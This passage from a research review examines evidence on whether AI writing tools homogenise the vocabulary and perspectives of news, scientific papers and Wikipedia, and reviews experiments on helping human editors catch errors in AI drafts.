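This is good evidence that polishing does not usually change a text's topic, but a polished text can have a high similarity score even if its conclusion has changed, as the conclusion of the student essay about self-driving cars did.

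Rewriting also removed some signs of who had written a text. Software that guessed authors' traits, such as age, personality and political affiliation, was about six percentage points less accurate on the rewritten versions. When it guessed wrong, it tended to guess that the author was older, male or a Democrat. An opinion page that publishes people from many backgrounds could therefore read as if its writers came from fewer.

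### AI words without a loss of vocabulary

Studies that looked only at news have found changes in individual words but no clear fall in lexical diversity. *Testing English News Articles for Lexical Homogenization* (Fitterer, Gangl and Ulbrich, 2025) compared 33,020 articles from 2018 with 29,047 from 2024, all from a collection that covers 20 countries.

Fitterer and colleagues used three measures of lexical diversity that depend less on text length than the type-token ratio does. MATTR averages the ratio over a moving window of 50 words. MTLD is the average number of words before the ratio falls below 0.72. The Maas score uses logarithms to correct for length, and a lower score means more diversity. They also counted words that LLMs favour, such as "delve", using a list other researchers had compiled from biomedical abstracts. To estimate random variation, they split each year's articles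 in half and compared the halves.

| Measure | 2018 | 2024 | Change | Random variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATTR | 0.8801 | 0.8812 | 0.0011 | 0.0011 |
| Maas | 0.0147 | 0.0148 | 0.0001 | 0.0002 |
| MTLD | 214 | 255 | 40 | 5 |
| Share of AI-style words | 0.230% | 0.347% | 0.117 points | 0.016 points |

Two measures of lexical diversity, MATTR and Maas, hardly changed. A third, MTLD, rose, which would mean more diverse vocabulary. The share of AI-style words rose by half, but the study compares only two years, so it can't show whether that rise began before ChatGPT.

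Juzek (2026), in *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages*, looked for the same kind of change in many more languages. For each one, Juzek gave GPT-4.1 mini the first halves of up to 100,000 news sentences from 2020 and 2021, and compared its continuations with the real ones. The score for each word was

log(share of model continuations with the word ÷ share of human continuations with it)

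In English, "emphasize" appeared in 5,180 of the model's continuations and 16 of the human ones. The model overused verbs with this meaning in 24 of the 34 languages.

Juzek then counted how often each language's 20 most overused words appeared in published news. Between 2020–21 and 2023–24, these words became more frequent in 26 of the 34 languages, and the average change across all 34 was an increase of 15.1%. Their frequency rose by 25.5% in English and 70.8% in German. Comparison words that the model used about as often as people did became 4.5% less frequent on average. The overused words became much rarer in Persian, Japanese and Korean, possibly because the mix of news sites in the collection changed. Juzek could not check this because the data don't identify the source of each sentence.

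The increases are small compared with how much the model overuses these words. If 1% of English news sentences came straight from a model that used "emphasize" 300 times as often as people do, the word would have become about four times as common. Either few unedited model sentences were published, or models use the word much less when they write a whole article from notes.

Word choices can converge even if lexical diversity stays the same. If every newspaper replaced "stressed" with "emphasized", each article would contain as many different words as before, but the articles would have more words in common. Fitterer and colleagues measured diversity one article at a time, which would not detect this convergence, and they doubt that such measures suit the question. Sourati and colleagues measured differences between articles, which is closer to what homogenisation means, but these were differences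 in complexity, and two equally complex articles can use entirely different words.

The word counts also don't imply that languages are becoming more similar overall, as Juzek points out. A journalist who writes "emphasize" more often may otherwise write nothing like her colleagues. A model's word preferences also depend on its maker. Juzek found that the preferences of GPT-4.1 mini had a correlation of 0.85 with those of Anthropic's Haiku, but only 0.46 with those of Google's Gemini.

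### Scientific papers

The use of AI-favoured words has increased much more in science than in news. Kousha and Thelwall (2025) tracked 12 of these words in six databases of scholarly work, including Web of Science. Between 2022 and 2024, the use of "delve" increased by about 1,500%, "underscore" by 1,000% and "intricate" by 700%. Juzek suggests this is because journalists usually write in a language they know very well, whereas many scientists have to publish in a second language and have more use for a model's help.

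Help from generative AI may make papers from different countries more alike. *Does Scientific Writing Converge to U.S. English?* (2025) compared papers written with and without generative AI, and found that AI use was associated with greater similarity to American scientific writing. This may benefit researchers whose English used to count against them, and the paper weighs that benefit against the loss of linguistic diversity.

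*How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (Kosch, Hedderich and colleagues, 2026) analysed the full text of 14,262 papers published between 1982 and 2026 at CHI, a leading conference on human-computer interaction. Words became longer and the papers harder to read, but vocabulary became more varied and sentence rhythm did not become more uniform, which gives reason for caution about claims of homogenisation. The use of words typical of AI-generated text spiked around 2024 and then declined. This doesn't show that researchers stopped using AI, because they may have learned to delete words like "delve", or newer models may use them less.

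Kosch and colleagues also measured convergence directly by counting the four-word sequences that different papers had in common. They compared 25 papers at a time, using only the first 2,000 words of each, so that growth in the number and length of papers would not affect the result. Shared phrasing began to rise in 2021, but the increase had disappeared by 2026. The first CHI authors who could have used widely available AI tools submitted their papers in September 2023.

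The conference also replaced its page limit with a word limit in 2021, and the number of papers grew from 746 that year to 1,703 in 2026. Either change could have affected how people wrote. Software could recognise recent papers from words such as "the" and "of" alone, so more than the subject matter had changed. Kosch and colleagues conclude that LLMs accelerated a shift that had already begun. There is good evidence that the shift began before LLMs, but it is harder to know how it would have continued without them.

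### When a similarity score measures length

Embedding similarity compares meaning rather than counting words, but its scores can change with text length alone. *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* (Liu and Shu, 2026) re-examines Liu's earlier finding that conservative comments on Reddit became more alike after late 2022, while liberal ones changed much less.

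They cut each of 20,000 comments to different lengths, so that the authors and topics stayed the same. With the software from the earlier study, average similarity rose from 0.904 at ten words to 0.968 at 150 words. This increase was eight times as large as the change that the earlier study had linked to the period after ChatGPT.

Liu and Shu also ran a placebo test, replacing every comment with a random one of about the same length, from any period and either political side. The random comments reproduced 81% of the apparent difference between conservatives and liberals. Conservatives' comments had shrunk from an average of 109 words in 2019 to 61 in 2022, and then stopped shrinking. The shrinking had made their comments look increasingly diverse, so when it stopped, the change looked like a new trend towards uniformity.

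The reason lies in how the average is calculated. The software represents each text as a vector, a list of numbers that gives a direction in space. For a large group, the average similarity is almost exactly

average similarity ≈ squared length of the group's average vector

Anything all the vectors share therefore raises the similarity score. Some software gives nearly all texts a similar direction, and longer texts lie closer to that direction. With the software from the earlier study, pairs of random Reddit comments had an average similarity of 0.924, which left little room for differences in meaning to affect the score. Software designed to compare sentences usually did better, but one of the two such programs tested was also sensitive to length.

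Liu and Shu reviewed 31 studies and rated ten as at risk of the error: six of the 12 that compared periods and four of the 19 that compared groups at one time. This rating means only that the conditions for the error exist. Finding out whether a result holds requires reanalysing the data.

Moon and colleagues compared college application essays by 372,793 people from before and after ChatGPT's release, and found that the later essays had more varied words but less varied ideas. If the essays' average length changed, some of the apparent drop in variety of ideas could be an artefact of length. The evidence of convergence towards American scientific English may have the same weakness, because it relies on SciBERT, which belongs to a family of models that Liu and Shu consider unsuitable for this purpose unless researchers adapt them.

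In the Danish simulation by Johansen and Baumann, the AI articles were shorter than the originals, which alone could have made some collections look more varied. Length can't easily explain the whole result, though, because replacing original reporting with rewrites of single articles made the coverage less varied.

Doshi and Hauser's experiment with short stories holds up better. Liu and Shu recalculated the similarities with three kinds of software and found the stories written with AI ideas more alike every time. The effect reversed when they applied a common correction, which subtracts the average vector of all the texts from each text's vector and rescales the result. They therefore recommend comparing texts of similar length instead of using this correction, and publishing the placebo test beside the main result.

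This criticism doesn't apply to Sourati and colleagues' main finding, which doesn't rely on embeddings. But most of the features in their complexity score depend on length in other ways. Repeating the analysis on passages of equal length would be a simple way to check for this, and it would be most useful for the unexplained drop at Patch.

### Other reasons why texts change

Changes in who publishes can look like changes in how people write. In one of the Reddit forums, users who had joined after December 2022 wrote 73% of the later comments by conservatives. If a news collection adds hundreds of small sites that print the same agency reports, its articles will become more alike even if no journalist writes differently. To rule this out, researchers need to follow the same outlets, and preferably the same writers, over time.

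House rules and standard text can have similar effects. The publisher's standard permission notice appeared much more often in the CHI papers in some years than in others, which created a false trend in shared phrasing until Kosch and colleagues removed the notice. News sites also repeat text, such as subscription appeals and author notes. Owners share articles between newspapers, so one article can appear in a dataset several times.

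Search optimisation also makes articles more alike. An editor who wants readers searching for "rent cap" to find her article will put those words in the headline and the opening sentence, and so will her rivals. None of these studies of news measures this effect.

Events also affect how similar texts are. Liu and Shu found that comments in both Reddit forums became markedly more alike in the week of a major political event and the week after, and that the effect had disappeared by the sixth week. The week's dominant topic explained 78% of the variation in similarity in one forum and 44% in the other. Differences between news from 2018 and 2024 may therefore partly reflect the different events of those years.

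People can also pick up AI words without using AI. Yakura and colleagues, cited by Kosch and colleagues, found that words typical of ChatGPT were becoming more common in unscripted speech on academic podcasts. In a 2021 experiment cited by Fitterer and colleagues, merely seeing machine-generated text before writing influenced both the meaning and the sentence structure of what people wrote. A newspaper that banned AI could therefore still print words such as "delve" more often than it used to.

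Unlike the others, this explanation still makes AI the cause, but it means that a count of AI-favoured words can't show how many articles a model wrote. Comparing flagged and unflagged articles from the same newspapers would help. If the words became equally common in both, imitation or fashion would be a better explanation than AI drafting. The comparison would be imperfect because the detector would miss some articles that a model wrote.

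## Whether the range of perspectives has narrowed

Newspapers can describe an event in nearly the same words and still report different people's views of it. López-García and Gonzalez Arias (2026), in *AI is making journalistic language more repetitive and predictable*, argue that more uniform language leaves a society less able to describe and debate its problems. They may be right, but their article is an opinion piece and presents no measurements. The changes in vocabulary and sentence structure since ChatGPT are only weak evidence about perspectives, so researchers have to count perspectives separately.

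### Counting perspectives

Researchers can measure viewpoint diversity by counting sources, framings and positions. Sources are the people and organisations an article quotes or relies on. A framing is the aspect of a story that an article emphasises. For example, an article can present a rent cap as relief for tenants or as a threat to investment. A position is what someone argues for. *Structuring the Space of Perspectives* (2026), a survey of such concepts, also includes arguments, because they can become less varied even when positions stay balanced, as in *Argument Collapse*.

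All of these are properties of what publishers put out, and readers see only part of it. The media scholar Philip Napoli therefore separates source diversity (who produces the news) and content diversity (what they produce) from exposure diversity (what audiences encounter). Yu, Chi and colleagues (2026) apply this scheme to AI in *How Generative AI Redefines Personalization and Diversity in the Newsroom*.

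Measures of wording can misjudge the range of perspectives in a set of articles. Suppose ten news sites cover a rent cap by rewriting the same press release from the landlords' association. One turns it into questions and answers, another opens with a family that owns a single building, and a third leads with the figures. The articles share few phrases, so they score as diverse even though they all rely on one source. If the ten sites instead used the same model and template, but each reporter interviewed someone different, such as a tenant, a builder or a housing lawyer, the articles would score as almost identical despite containing ten people's accounts.

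The effective number that Wright and colleagues calculated for claims can also be applied to sources. It is 1 for the first set of articles and 10 for the second, if each source gets equal space. But if one article in the second set attracts 91% of the readers and the others 1% each, the effective number of sources that readers encounter is about 1.6.

A higher count of perspectives isn't always better. *Structuring the Space of Perspectives* warns against treating fringe or harmful positions as another point on a spectrum. A newspaper could raise its count by quoting someone who denied that a council vote had taken place, but the quote wouldn't inform readers.

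### Copying before AI

Journalists were copying each other on a large scale long before they had LLMs. In *The Production of Information in an Online World*, Cagé, Hervé and Viaud (2017) collected the documents that the main French news media published online in 2013, about 2.5 million in all, and grouped them into 25,000 stories. They then used software to find passages identical to something already published about the same event. Only 32.6% of the content was original. A quarter of the stories appeared on another outlet's site in under four minutes, too quickly for that outlet to have called a source.

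Much of this copying was legitimate, because the outlets paid news agencies for the right to use their reports. Excluding agency material, outlets still copied an average of 16% of their content from elsewhere, and only 3.4% of documents credited the competitor they had copied.

The news people read was less repetitive than the news the outlets published, so counting articles alone would overstate how uniform the public's news was. Cagé and colleagues estimate that original content made up between 45% and 61% of online news consumption, depending on how they converted social media shares into readers.

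British newspapers also relied on news agency copy and public relations material. In *The Quality and Independence of British Journalism*, Lewis, Williams and colleagues traced the origins of 2,207 domestic stories that five national papers printed during two weeks of 2006. 30% of the stories reproduced copy from agencies or other media almost directly, and another 19% depended largely on it, but the papers credited an agency for only 1%. The researchers traced 19% of the stories mainly or wholly to public relations material. The true share is probably higher, since they counted only cases where they could find the original material.

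Businesses were more than three times as successful as charities, campaign groups and civic groups at getting their material into the news. The model's draft about the rent cap, with its landlords' association and two developers, could easily have come from an ordinary newsroom in 2006.

Boczkowski studied how often Argentina's leading newspapers covered the same stories, and found that the overlap grew over a decade in print and over each day online. Nieman Lab's *The news we get is McDonald’s* (2010) describes how this happened. Each newspaper had a "cablera", a staff member who watched competitors' websites all day and sent alerts to colleagues, who were expected to write six to eight stories daily. Journalists ran a risk if they missed a rival's story but not if they repeated it. Readers weren't asking for so much repetition. *Pablo J. Boczkowski, News at Work* (Weiss, 2011) reports that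 the stories journalists featured overlapped more between sites than the stories readers clicked on.

AI-assisted news should be compared with this record, not with an ideal press in which every reporter finds their own sources. A machine-written article that relies on one press release narrows coverage only if it replaces a better-sourced one. The three studies cover different countries, measure different things, and predate ChatGPT by at least nine years. They show that heavy copying is old, but they don't provide a 2022 baseline for measuring change.

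Repeating the French study today could also produce misleading results. Its software recognised only identical wording, so if French sites now had models rephrase the competitors' text they used to paste, their content would appear more original even if they had cut their reporting. A new study would have to trace facts and quotations back to whoever first obtained them.

### Quotations, facts and sources in AI-assisted news

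Quotations are the easiest part of a perspective to count, and the study of American newspapers by Russell and colleagues offers some evidence on them. The researchers ran the detector on the quotations in 30,462 articles as well as on the surrounding text. Of the articles flagged as AI-written, 24% contained at least one quotation that the detector attributed to AI, compared with 3% of those it classified as human-written.

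An invented quotation replaces a real person's view. However, these quotations may not be invented, because a spokesperson may have used a model to write a statement that the newspaper then quoted correctly. Many of the AI-written articles also contained authentic quotations. The researchers did not count whom the articles quoted, so these figures would not show a change in how often landlords, for example, were quoted compared with tenants.

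Yu and colleagues measured what models leave out when they rewrite a finished story. They had four models rewrite each of 12 news articles from Germany, Australia and China for five audiences, including young people, older radio listeners and specialists. Half of the 480 versions came from a plain request, and half from one that told the model to preserve the facts, the attributions and the balance between positions. A researcher and a journalist had picked out two to four points in each article that a reader needed to understand it.

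Another model classified none of the omissions as changing an article's main idea, and people checked its classifications on 40 versions. But the versions kept only 71% to 80% of the essential points, depending on which model wrote them. Instructing the models to preserve the meaning raised this share by 3 to 9 percentage points. Versions for different audiences also omitted different points. One German article described a plan to turn vacant buildings into affordable housing. A version for young readers left out that safety requirements would still apply, while the version for people with limited German included it.

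The omissions partly reflect the assignment, because the English and German versions had to fit into 120 to 180 words. A journalist cutting a story to that length would also drop things, but the experiment had no journalists for comparison. Johansen and Baumann (2025) make that comparison in *AI-driven imitation can increase semantic diversity in news while omitting source information*, an updated version of their Danish simulation. Given the same agency report, a model omitted 25.4% of the names of people, places and organisations, and journalists omitted 11.8%. The journalists may have kept more names because they copied more of the text.

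AI tools can also narrow the range of perspectives during research. Yu and colleagues interviewed 16 media professionals in Europe and the Asia-Pacific region, many of whom used AI tools in their work. One reporter's tool could not find sources in Arabic when she was looking for material on a Middle Eastern foundation. When she researched a subject she had covered before, the answer consisted entirely of her own earlier articles. Another interviewee noticed that a tool gave opposite answers when she framed her question differently, and supported both with articles from the same outlet.

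To see how AI systems overlook a source, the researchers asked three of them about a German factory's permit to extract groundwater. The investigative newsroom CORRECTIV had published the figures on an open web page. Two systems said they could not find the figures, and the third gave wrong ones. When the researchers supplied the link, all three answered correctly. The researchers ran only four such tests, chosen as illustrations, so the results can't show how often this happens.

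Interviewees mostly described such gaps as problems of accuracy or skill, which a better prompt or a newer model would solve. They worried about diversity in news tailored to readers, but much less in their own research. If other journalists think the same way, an editor who wants to know whether her newsroom's range of sources has narrowed will learn little by asking the reporters.

None of these studies counted the sources, framings and positions in a newsroom's articles before and after it began using an AI model. Without such a count, nobody can say whether AI has narrowed the perspectives in published news, or by how much.

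### When a model makes an article more neutral

Readers' impressions offer some indirect evidence. In *How LLMs Influence Perceived Bias in Journalism*, Kaeberlein and Alikhani (2025) had GPT-4o edit 11 news articles on subjects such as politics and social issues, and write a new article on the same topic as each. Six people then rated the articles from −3 to 3 on five scales, without knowing which were which.

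The researchers split the articles by whether their original ratings were negative or positive. The table gives the median change after GPT-4o edited the articles, with the p-value in brackets.

| Scale (from −3 to 3) | Originally negative | Originally positive |
|---|---|---|
| Political lean (left to right) | +0.71 (0.02) | −0.75 (0.07) |
| Racial bias (against to supportive) | +0.75 (0.40) | −0.13 (0.69) |
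| Gender bias (against to supportive) | +0.88 (0.38) | 0.00 (0.70) |
| Tone (hostile to warm) | +0.58 (0.19) | −1.17 (0.08) |
| Apparent factuality (low to high) | +1.25 (0.13) | +0.30 (0.83) |

Kaeberlein and Alikhani conclude that models rarely add new bias and often move text towards neutrality. In the political ratings, left-leaning articles moved right and right-leaning ones moved left, so the articles became more alike while the average lean hardly changed (−0.008). An editor who tracked only a newspaper's average lean would miss this narrowing.

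However, the evidence is weak. Of the 20 median changes the study reports for edited and newly written articles, only two have a p-value below 0.05. The exact form of the statistical test can give a p-value that low only if a group has at least six articles. The 11 articles were split into two groups, so at most one group on each scale could have reached that level.

Some of the apparent movement towards the middle may also be due to chance. When researchers group articles by their first rating, the extreme groups include some articles that landed there partly by chance, so a second rating will tend to be more moderate even if the text is unchanged. Rating the original articles twice would have shown how much of the movement came from this effect.

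The study also raises the concern that neutral editing removes the voices of minorities, which is reasonable but unproven. An article could earn a high score on the study's racial scale by quoting the people affected. But among articles that began with positive scores, editing lowered the score by only 0.13, which could easily be chance, and nobody counted the quotations.

On average, readers rated the edited articles slightly more factual than the originals (by 0.30 points) and the newly written ones less factual (by 0.41). They also tended to find politely written articles more truthful. A model that improves the wording of a hostile or poorly supported article may therefore make it more persuasive without changing its claims. The changes for edited articles are again not statistically reliable, but they are consistent with the older research in which people take ease of reading as a sign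 of truth.

Neutral wording can remove a perspective or only its tone, depending on whether the edit keeps the claim. Suppose a column about the rent cap says "Greedy landlords are driving families out of this city". A model might change this to "Tenants' groups say that landlords' rent increases are forcing families to leave", which removes the anger but still tells the reader who is accusing whom of what. If the model instead writes "Some residents have expressed concern about affordability", the accusation is lost too, although both versions would probably score as neutral.

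*Can AI Debias the News?* (2026) found that AI rewrites of partisan news made people on the other side more receptive only when the model changed the ideological framing, not when it merely softened the language. Softer language can therefore leave a perspective recognisable. A small change can also introduce a framing into an even-toned sentence. A producer interviewed by Yu and colleagues compared "they opened their shops again" with "they could open their shops again". The second wording suggests that something, perhaps an attack, had kept the shops closed.

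Publishers can't yet rely on a model to judge whether the range of perspectives has narrowed. The models in *Can AI Debias the News?* consistently overestimated how well their own rewrites would work. Kaeberlein and Alikhani also tested an LLM-based tool for rating media bias, and on the four scales they used, its ratings matched those of their human readers between 18% and 39% of the time. The tool rated almost every neutral article as left-leaning, so its measurements of whether the news had narrowed might reflect its own errors rather than changes in the news.

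### Wikipedia

Wikipedia is a useful comparison because its volunteers already aim for a neutral tone, so it loses little if a model makes its articles sound alike. It matters more which subjects have articles and whose accounts those articles rely on.

Some new Wikipedia articles contain AI text. Wiki Education, which trains students and academics to write for Wikipedia, reports in *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* that the Pangram detector flagged 178 (about 6%) of 3,078 new articles from its programmes since 2022. These writers had training and supervision, so the share among all new articles could be quite different. *Generative AI and Wikipedia*, a later update from Wiki Education, says that readers are likely to be unable to confirm flagged text in the source it cites.

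Wikipedia's editors have responded with increasingly strict rules. An early one, described in 404 Media's *Wikipedia Editors Adopt ‘Speedy Deletion’ Policy for AI Slop Articles*, lets an administrator quickly delete an AI-generated article that meets certain criteria. Until March 2026, the English edition's guideline prohibited only new articles that a model had written from scratch. Adair (2026), in *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*, reports that editors then extended it to all LLM-generated content, in both new and existing articles. More than 40 editors discussed the proposal, which had overwhelming support.

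Editors may still ask a model to suggest improvements to their own writing, "provided the LLM doesn’t introduce content of its own". They may also use AI for translation. The Ukrainian edition adopted a similar ban in May 2026. According to InternetUA's *Українська Вікіпедія заборонила писати статті за допомогою ШІ* (2026), the edition allows AI translation only if the editor knows both languages and checks the result carefully.

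The exception for translation could have a larger effect on perspectives than the ban. A translated article keeps the original edition's choice of facts and sources. That is usually a gain when a small language has no article on the subject. But if the subject is a local dispute, speakers of the language may read an outsider's account instead of one they might have written. Wright and colleagues found that, for several countries, models answering in English already reflect the English Wikipedia more than local editions. Translation could also make the local editions less distinct.

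The Ukrainian safeguard also depends on enough bilingual editors, and a small edition may not have them. These rules are not evidence of how machine translation has affected such editions. To measure that, researchers would need to compare translated articles with ones that speakers of the language wrote on similar subjects, and count how many sources in each come from the places concerned.

### The case that AI widens coverage

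Supporters of AI in newsrooms argue that it can increase the range of perspectives, because the articles it helps produce would usually not be written otherwise. Cleveland.com and *The Plain Dealer*, in Ohio, are the best-known example of a newsroom using AI to cover places its reporters had not been reaching. Even a plain account of a town council's vote on rents adds to what the public can know if nobody would otherwise have written about the council.

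This is a strong argument where it applies, and the heavier use of AI in small American newspapers and in articles in languages other than English is consistent with it. But the same pattern would appear if owners were using models to replace reporters at small papers. To tell the two apart, researchers would need to count the places and people each newspaper covered before and after it started using AI.

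The gain in perspectives also depends on the model's sources. A reporter who attends a council meeting can talk to the tenants in the corridor, even if a model writes up her notes. When the model works from the council's minutes instead, the town still gets an article, but it relies on the council's own account. As an interviewee told Yu and colleagues, exclusive reporting depends on interviews and local knowledge that aren't online. Places without reporters tend to have the least of this material for a model to find.

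AI may be more helpful in choosing whom to call. Another journalist in the interviews admitted that reporters habitually consult the same experts, and thought AI could suggest others. In InternetUA's *Нема довіри. Вікіпедія не дозволить штучному інтелекту редагувати статті* (2026), Wikipedia co-founder Jimmy Wales similarly suggests that AI agents could alert editors to niche news they would otherwise miss, though he would not trust AI to edit the articles. A model used this way can add a source without supplying any of the text. Neither the journalist nor Wales gave figures on how often such suggestions lead to someone new.

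Readers encounter AI-generated pages from obscure sites. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) found that 27.8% of the sources cited by Microsoft's Copilot were AI-generated, according to Pangram. Across the AI search engines it sampled, 1,754 websites supplied AI-generated sources, and two-thirds of them supplied only one. These sources came from many publishers, but many of those publishers may have rewritten the same few reports, as the ten sites did with the landlords' press release.

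The argument about language is better supported. People who know a subject well but write English poorly have long had difficulty getting published, and a model can remove much of that difficulty. But in the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, AI suggestions widened Indian participants' vocabulary while making some of their descriptions more generic. A writer may therefore get published but lose some of what she had to tell readers. That loss is easier to avoid if she first writes the text in the language she knows best and uses the model only to translate or correct it.

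Translation can also bring news to people who had none in their own language. A media manager in Malaysia told Yu and colleagues about automating news bulletins for linguistic minorities. The researchers point out that these audiences could end up with mostly unchecked machine text while reporters and editors concentrate on the main bulletin. A minority-language bulletin translated from the main one would carry the minority's views only if the main bulletin had already included them.

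## Tests of remedies and the rules that rely on human review

Researchers have tested several ways to help people check text better, which publishers can try if they keep drafting with models. Few of the tests involved editors or whole articles, so the results are more useful for identifying weak remedies than for predicting how much a good one would help a newsroom.

### Deciding before seeing the machine's answer

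People who see a machine's answer first may never form their own. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tried to prevent this with cognitive forcing functions, steps that make people think before they accept a suggestion. Their 199 online participants looked at pictures of meals and tried to choose the ingredient with the most carbohydrate to replace. A simulated AI recognised the right ingredient 75% of the time. The simpler designs showed its suggestion and an explanation immediately, while the forcing designs first required people to give their own answer, wait 30 seconds or click a button.

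When the AI was wrong, people followed it 64% of the time in the simpler designs and 48% in the forcing designs. Forcing raised the share who found the right ingredient from 8% to 27%, but people who had no AI got 49% of the same items right. Across all the meals, including those the AI got right, forcing made no difference (57% against 56%). The three forcing designs did about equally well, so the experiment doesn't show that answering first is better than a pause.

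Tests with LLMs are less encouraging. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) had 70 doctors work through written cases with a version of GPT-4. Doctors who consulted it from the start scored 85%. Those who wrote down their own answers first scored 75% before seeing the model's output and 82% afterwards. The difference between 85% and 82% could easily be due to chance. The model alone outscored unaided doctors, so deferring to it usually helped, and the trial can't show which order protects people from its mistakes. The researchers also saw signs that the model's supposedly independent analysis followed the answers that doctors had pasted in. An editor may therefore get a more independent second opinion from a model if she doesn't share her own first.

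In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) studied a task closer to editing. They asked 214 people to review a model's plan and draft for five tasks, three of which contained planted errors. Some participants first answered questions about the plan's assumptions, some about what would happen if a step changed, and others answered both sets or none. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the questions about assumptions reduced over-reliance most. Those questions did better than the what-if questions, but no set did reliably better than no questions. After adjusting for the task and participants' characteristics, people who answered the assumption questions had lower odds of giving accurate feedback than people who answered none.

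Extra steps can backfire. In the emissions experiment, people objected less when they had to type their corrections. For an editor, deciding first makes most sense for catching omissions. She can list whom the story about the rent cap should quote before she opens the draft, so that the draft can't influence her list. None of these experiments tested that use.

### Marking doubtful passages

Software can colour the words in a draft that the model assigned a low probability. In an experiment reported in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), 192 people answered eight medical questions with the help of prepared AI answers, half of which were wrong. People who saw uncertain words in red accepted the AI's answer 73% of the time, compared with 67% for people who saw no marking. Neither this nor two other ways of showing uncertainty made people's final answers more accurate.

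Highlighting did somewhat better in *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024). On logic questions from the American law school entrance test, it helped people ignore bad advice, but they also tended to ignore good advice. A plain reminder to verify the answer gave a better balance between rejecting bad advice and accepting good advice on those questions, but not when people estimated quantities. According to the paper, users may learn to overlook a reminder they see every time.

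Markings can also mislead by what they leave out. *SpanUQ* (2026), which presents one method of marking, cautions that readers may assume the unmarked text has been checked. The method is weakest on confident errors, where a model repeats the same false claim however often it is asked. Students using Microsoft Word's checker made a similar mistake when they left errors in sentences that it had not underlined. In the rent story, software might colour the vote count but not the invented quotation.

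Marking contradictions may be more useful than marking improbable words. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), people relied less on wrong answers when the explanations contained inconsistencies. The paper suggests that software could find and highlight these, which would give an editor a reason for each mark.

### Linking each claim to its source

The best evidence on sources comes from *To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), in which 162 people judged 15 answers that an AI had supposedly extracted from three articles about conservation. About 30% of the answers were wrong. One group could open the full article, another saw the three most relevant paragraphs, and a third saw an LLM's explanation.

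| What people could consult | Seconds per answer | Overall accuracy | Answers accepted | Wrong answers caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 46 | 85.7% | 71.5% | about 74% |
| Three paragraphs | 33 | 83.1% | 64.7% | about 81% |
| LLM explanation | 25 | 80.8% | 86.5% | about 41% |

The last column follows from the two before it if exactly 30% of the answers each group saw were wrong. Overall accuracy didn't differ reliably between groups, although they differed greatly in what they missed. People given the LLM explanation accepted nearly every answer, which barely lowered their accuracy because most answers were right. The paragraphs worked well for simple facts. For answers that summarised several parts of an article, accuracy was highest with the full text, though its advantage over the paragraphs could be due to chance.

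The experiment's design put LLM explanations at a disadvantage, because the researchers told the model to justify each answer while participants believed that a different AI was checking it. An AI that actually checked the answers might do less harm. Still, a publisher should prefer a tool that retrieves the relevant passage to one that explains why the draft is right.

A link alone is a weaker aid. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), which tests whether models can back clinical claims with word-for-word quotes, notes that the mere presence of citations can mislead readers into thinking someone has verified the text. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) tested the citations of 14 models in research reports. As models searched more, their factual accuracy fell, while superficial measures of citation quality stayed stable. In a test with 63 students, *HoT* (2025) found that highlighting the supporting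 facts sped up checking but also tended to make people believe that the answer was right.

Even a genuine passage may not support the sentence that cites it. *Not Wrong, But Untrue* (2025), which tested AI tools on documents about litigation over TikTok, recommends that journalists ask whether a document makes an argument or only mentions the topic. Such errors are harder to spot than a wrong date because they sound plausible and fit the story people expect.

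### Planting errors to measure reviewers

A publisher can measure how many errors its editors miss by planting known errors in some drafts and counting how many they catch. Airports do something similar when they insert fake images of weapons into luggage scans. Planting errors would also make them more frequent, which might keep editors more alert.

A reliable figure takes many errors. If editors catch a share p of n planted errors, the margin of error is roughly

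±2 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

With 20 planted errors and a catch rate of 50%, the margin of error is about 22 percentage points either way. With 100 errors, it is 10 points. A small newsroom could measure its desk's catch rate over a year but could hardly rank individual editors. It would also need a reliable way to remove every planted error before publication, and staff should know about the tests. Some test drafts should leave out a source instead of including a false fact, because a desk that catches wrong dates may still not notice that a tenants' union is missing from a story.

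AI reviewers need the same test. In *Expediting data extraction using a large language model* (2025), researchers put errors into records that people had extracted from documents, then asked an LLM to review the records. It accepted nine of ten wrong publication dates. It also missed all 40 entries that the researchers had moved to the wrong place, and cited page numbers as evidence that the entries were correct. A person who saw those page numbers would have had good reason to check the entries less carefully.

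### Whether a second model shares the first one's blind spots

A second AI model can check a draft in seconds, but how well it finds errors depends heavily on whether it has the source material. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, gave three AI judges the same texts with and without the source. On one collection of claims, the judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the source, where 0.5 is chance, and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. Paying at least ten times as much for a judge did not make up for a missing source. Supplying only the most relevant 11% of the source preserved 98% of the judge's ability to find errors.

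*An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text* (Iwamoto, Omura and Ishihara, 2026) tested how well models find errors without any source to check against. The researchers, working at the Japanese publisher Nikkei, studied 234 published corrections and then planted similar errors in Nikkei articles. GPT-5.4 scored 52% on F1, which combines the share of errors found with the share of flags that were right. Stronger models have since appeared and will recall more names and dates, but they still can't verify what a council member said a few days ago unless someone gives them the recording.

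Given the same evidence, two models may still make the same mistake. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, had 15 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, judge the same claims in pairs. If p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, both accept a false claim with probability

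p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If two models each accept 20% of false claims and their errors are independent, both will accept the same false claim 4% of the time. The figure rises to 9.8% if their errors have a correlation of 0.36, the average that Gorbett and colleagues found within a model family using one method of reading the models' internal states. With a correlation of 0.26, their average across families, it is 8.2%. A checker from another family that accepts 30% of false claims would raise it to 10.8%, while one from the same family that accepts only 10% would lower it to 6.3%. A checker's accuracy can therefore matter more than whether it comes from a different family. In the study's data, pairing across families lowered the rate of shared acceptance only slightly, from 9.8% to 8.9%, and a second method showed a small increase.

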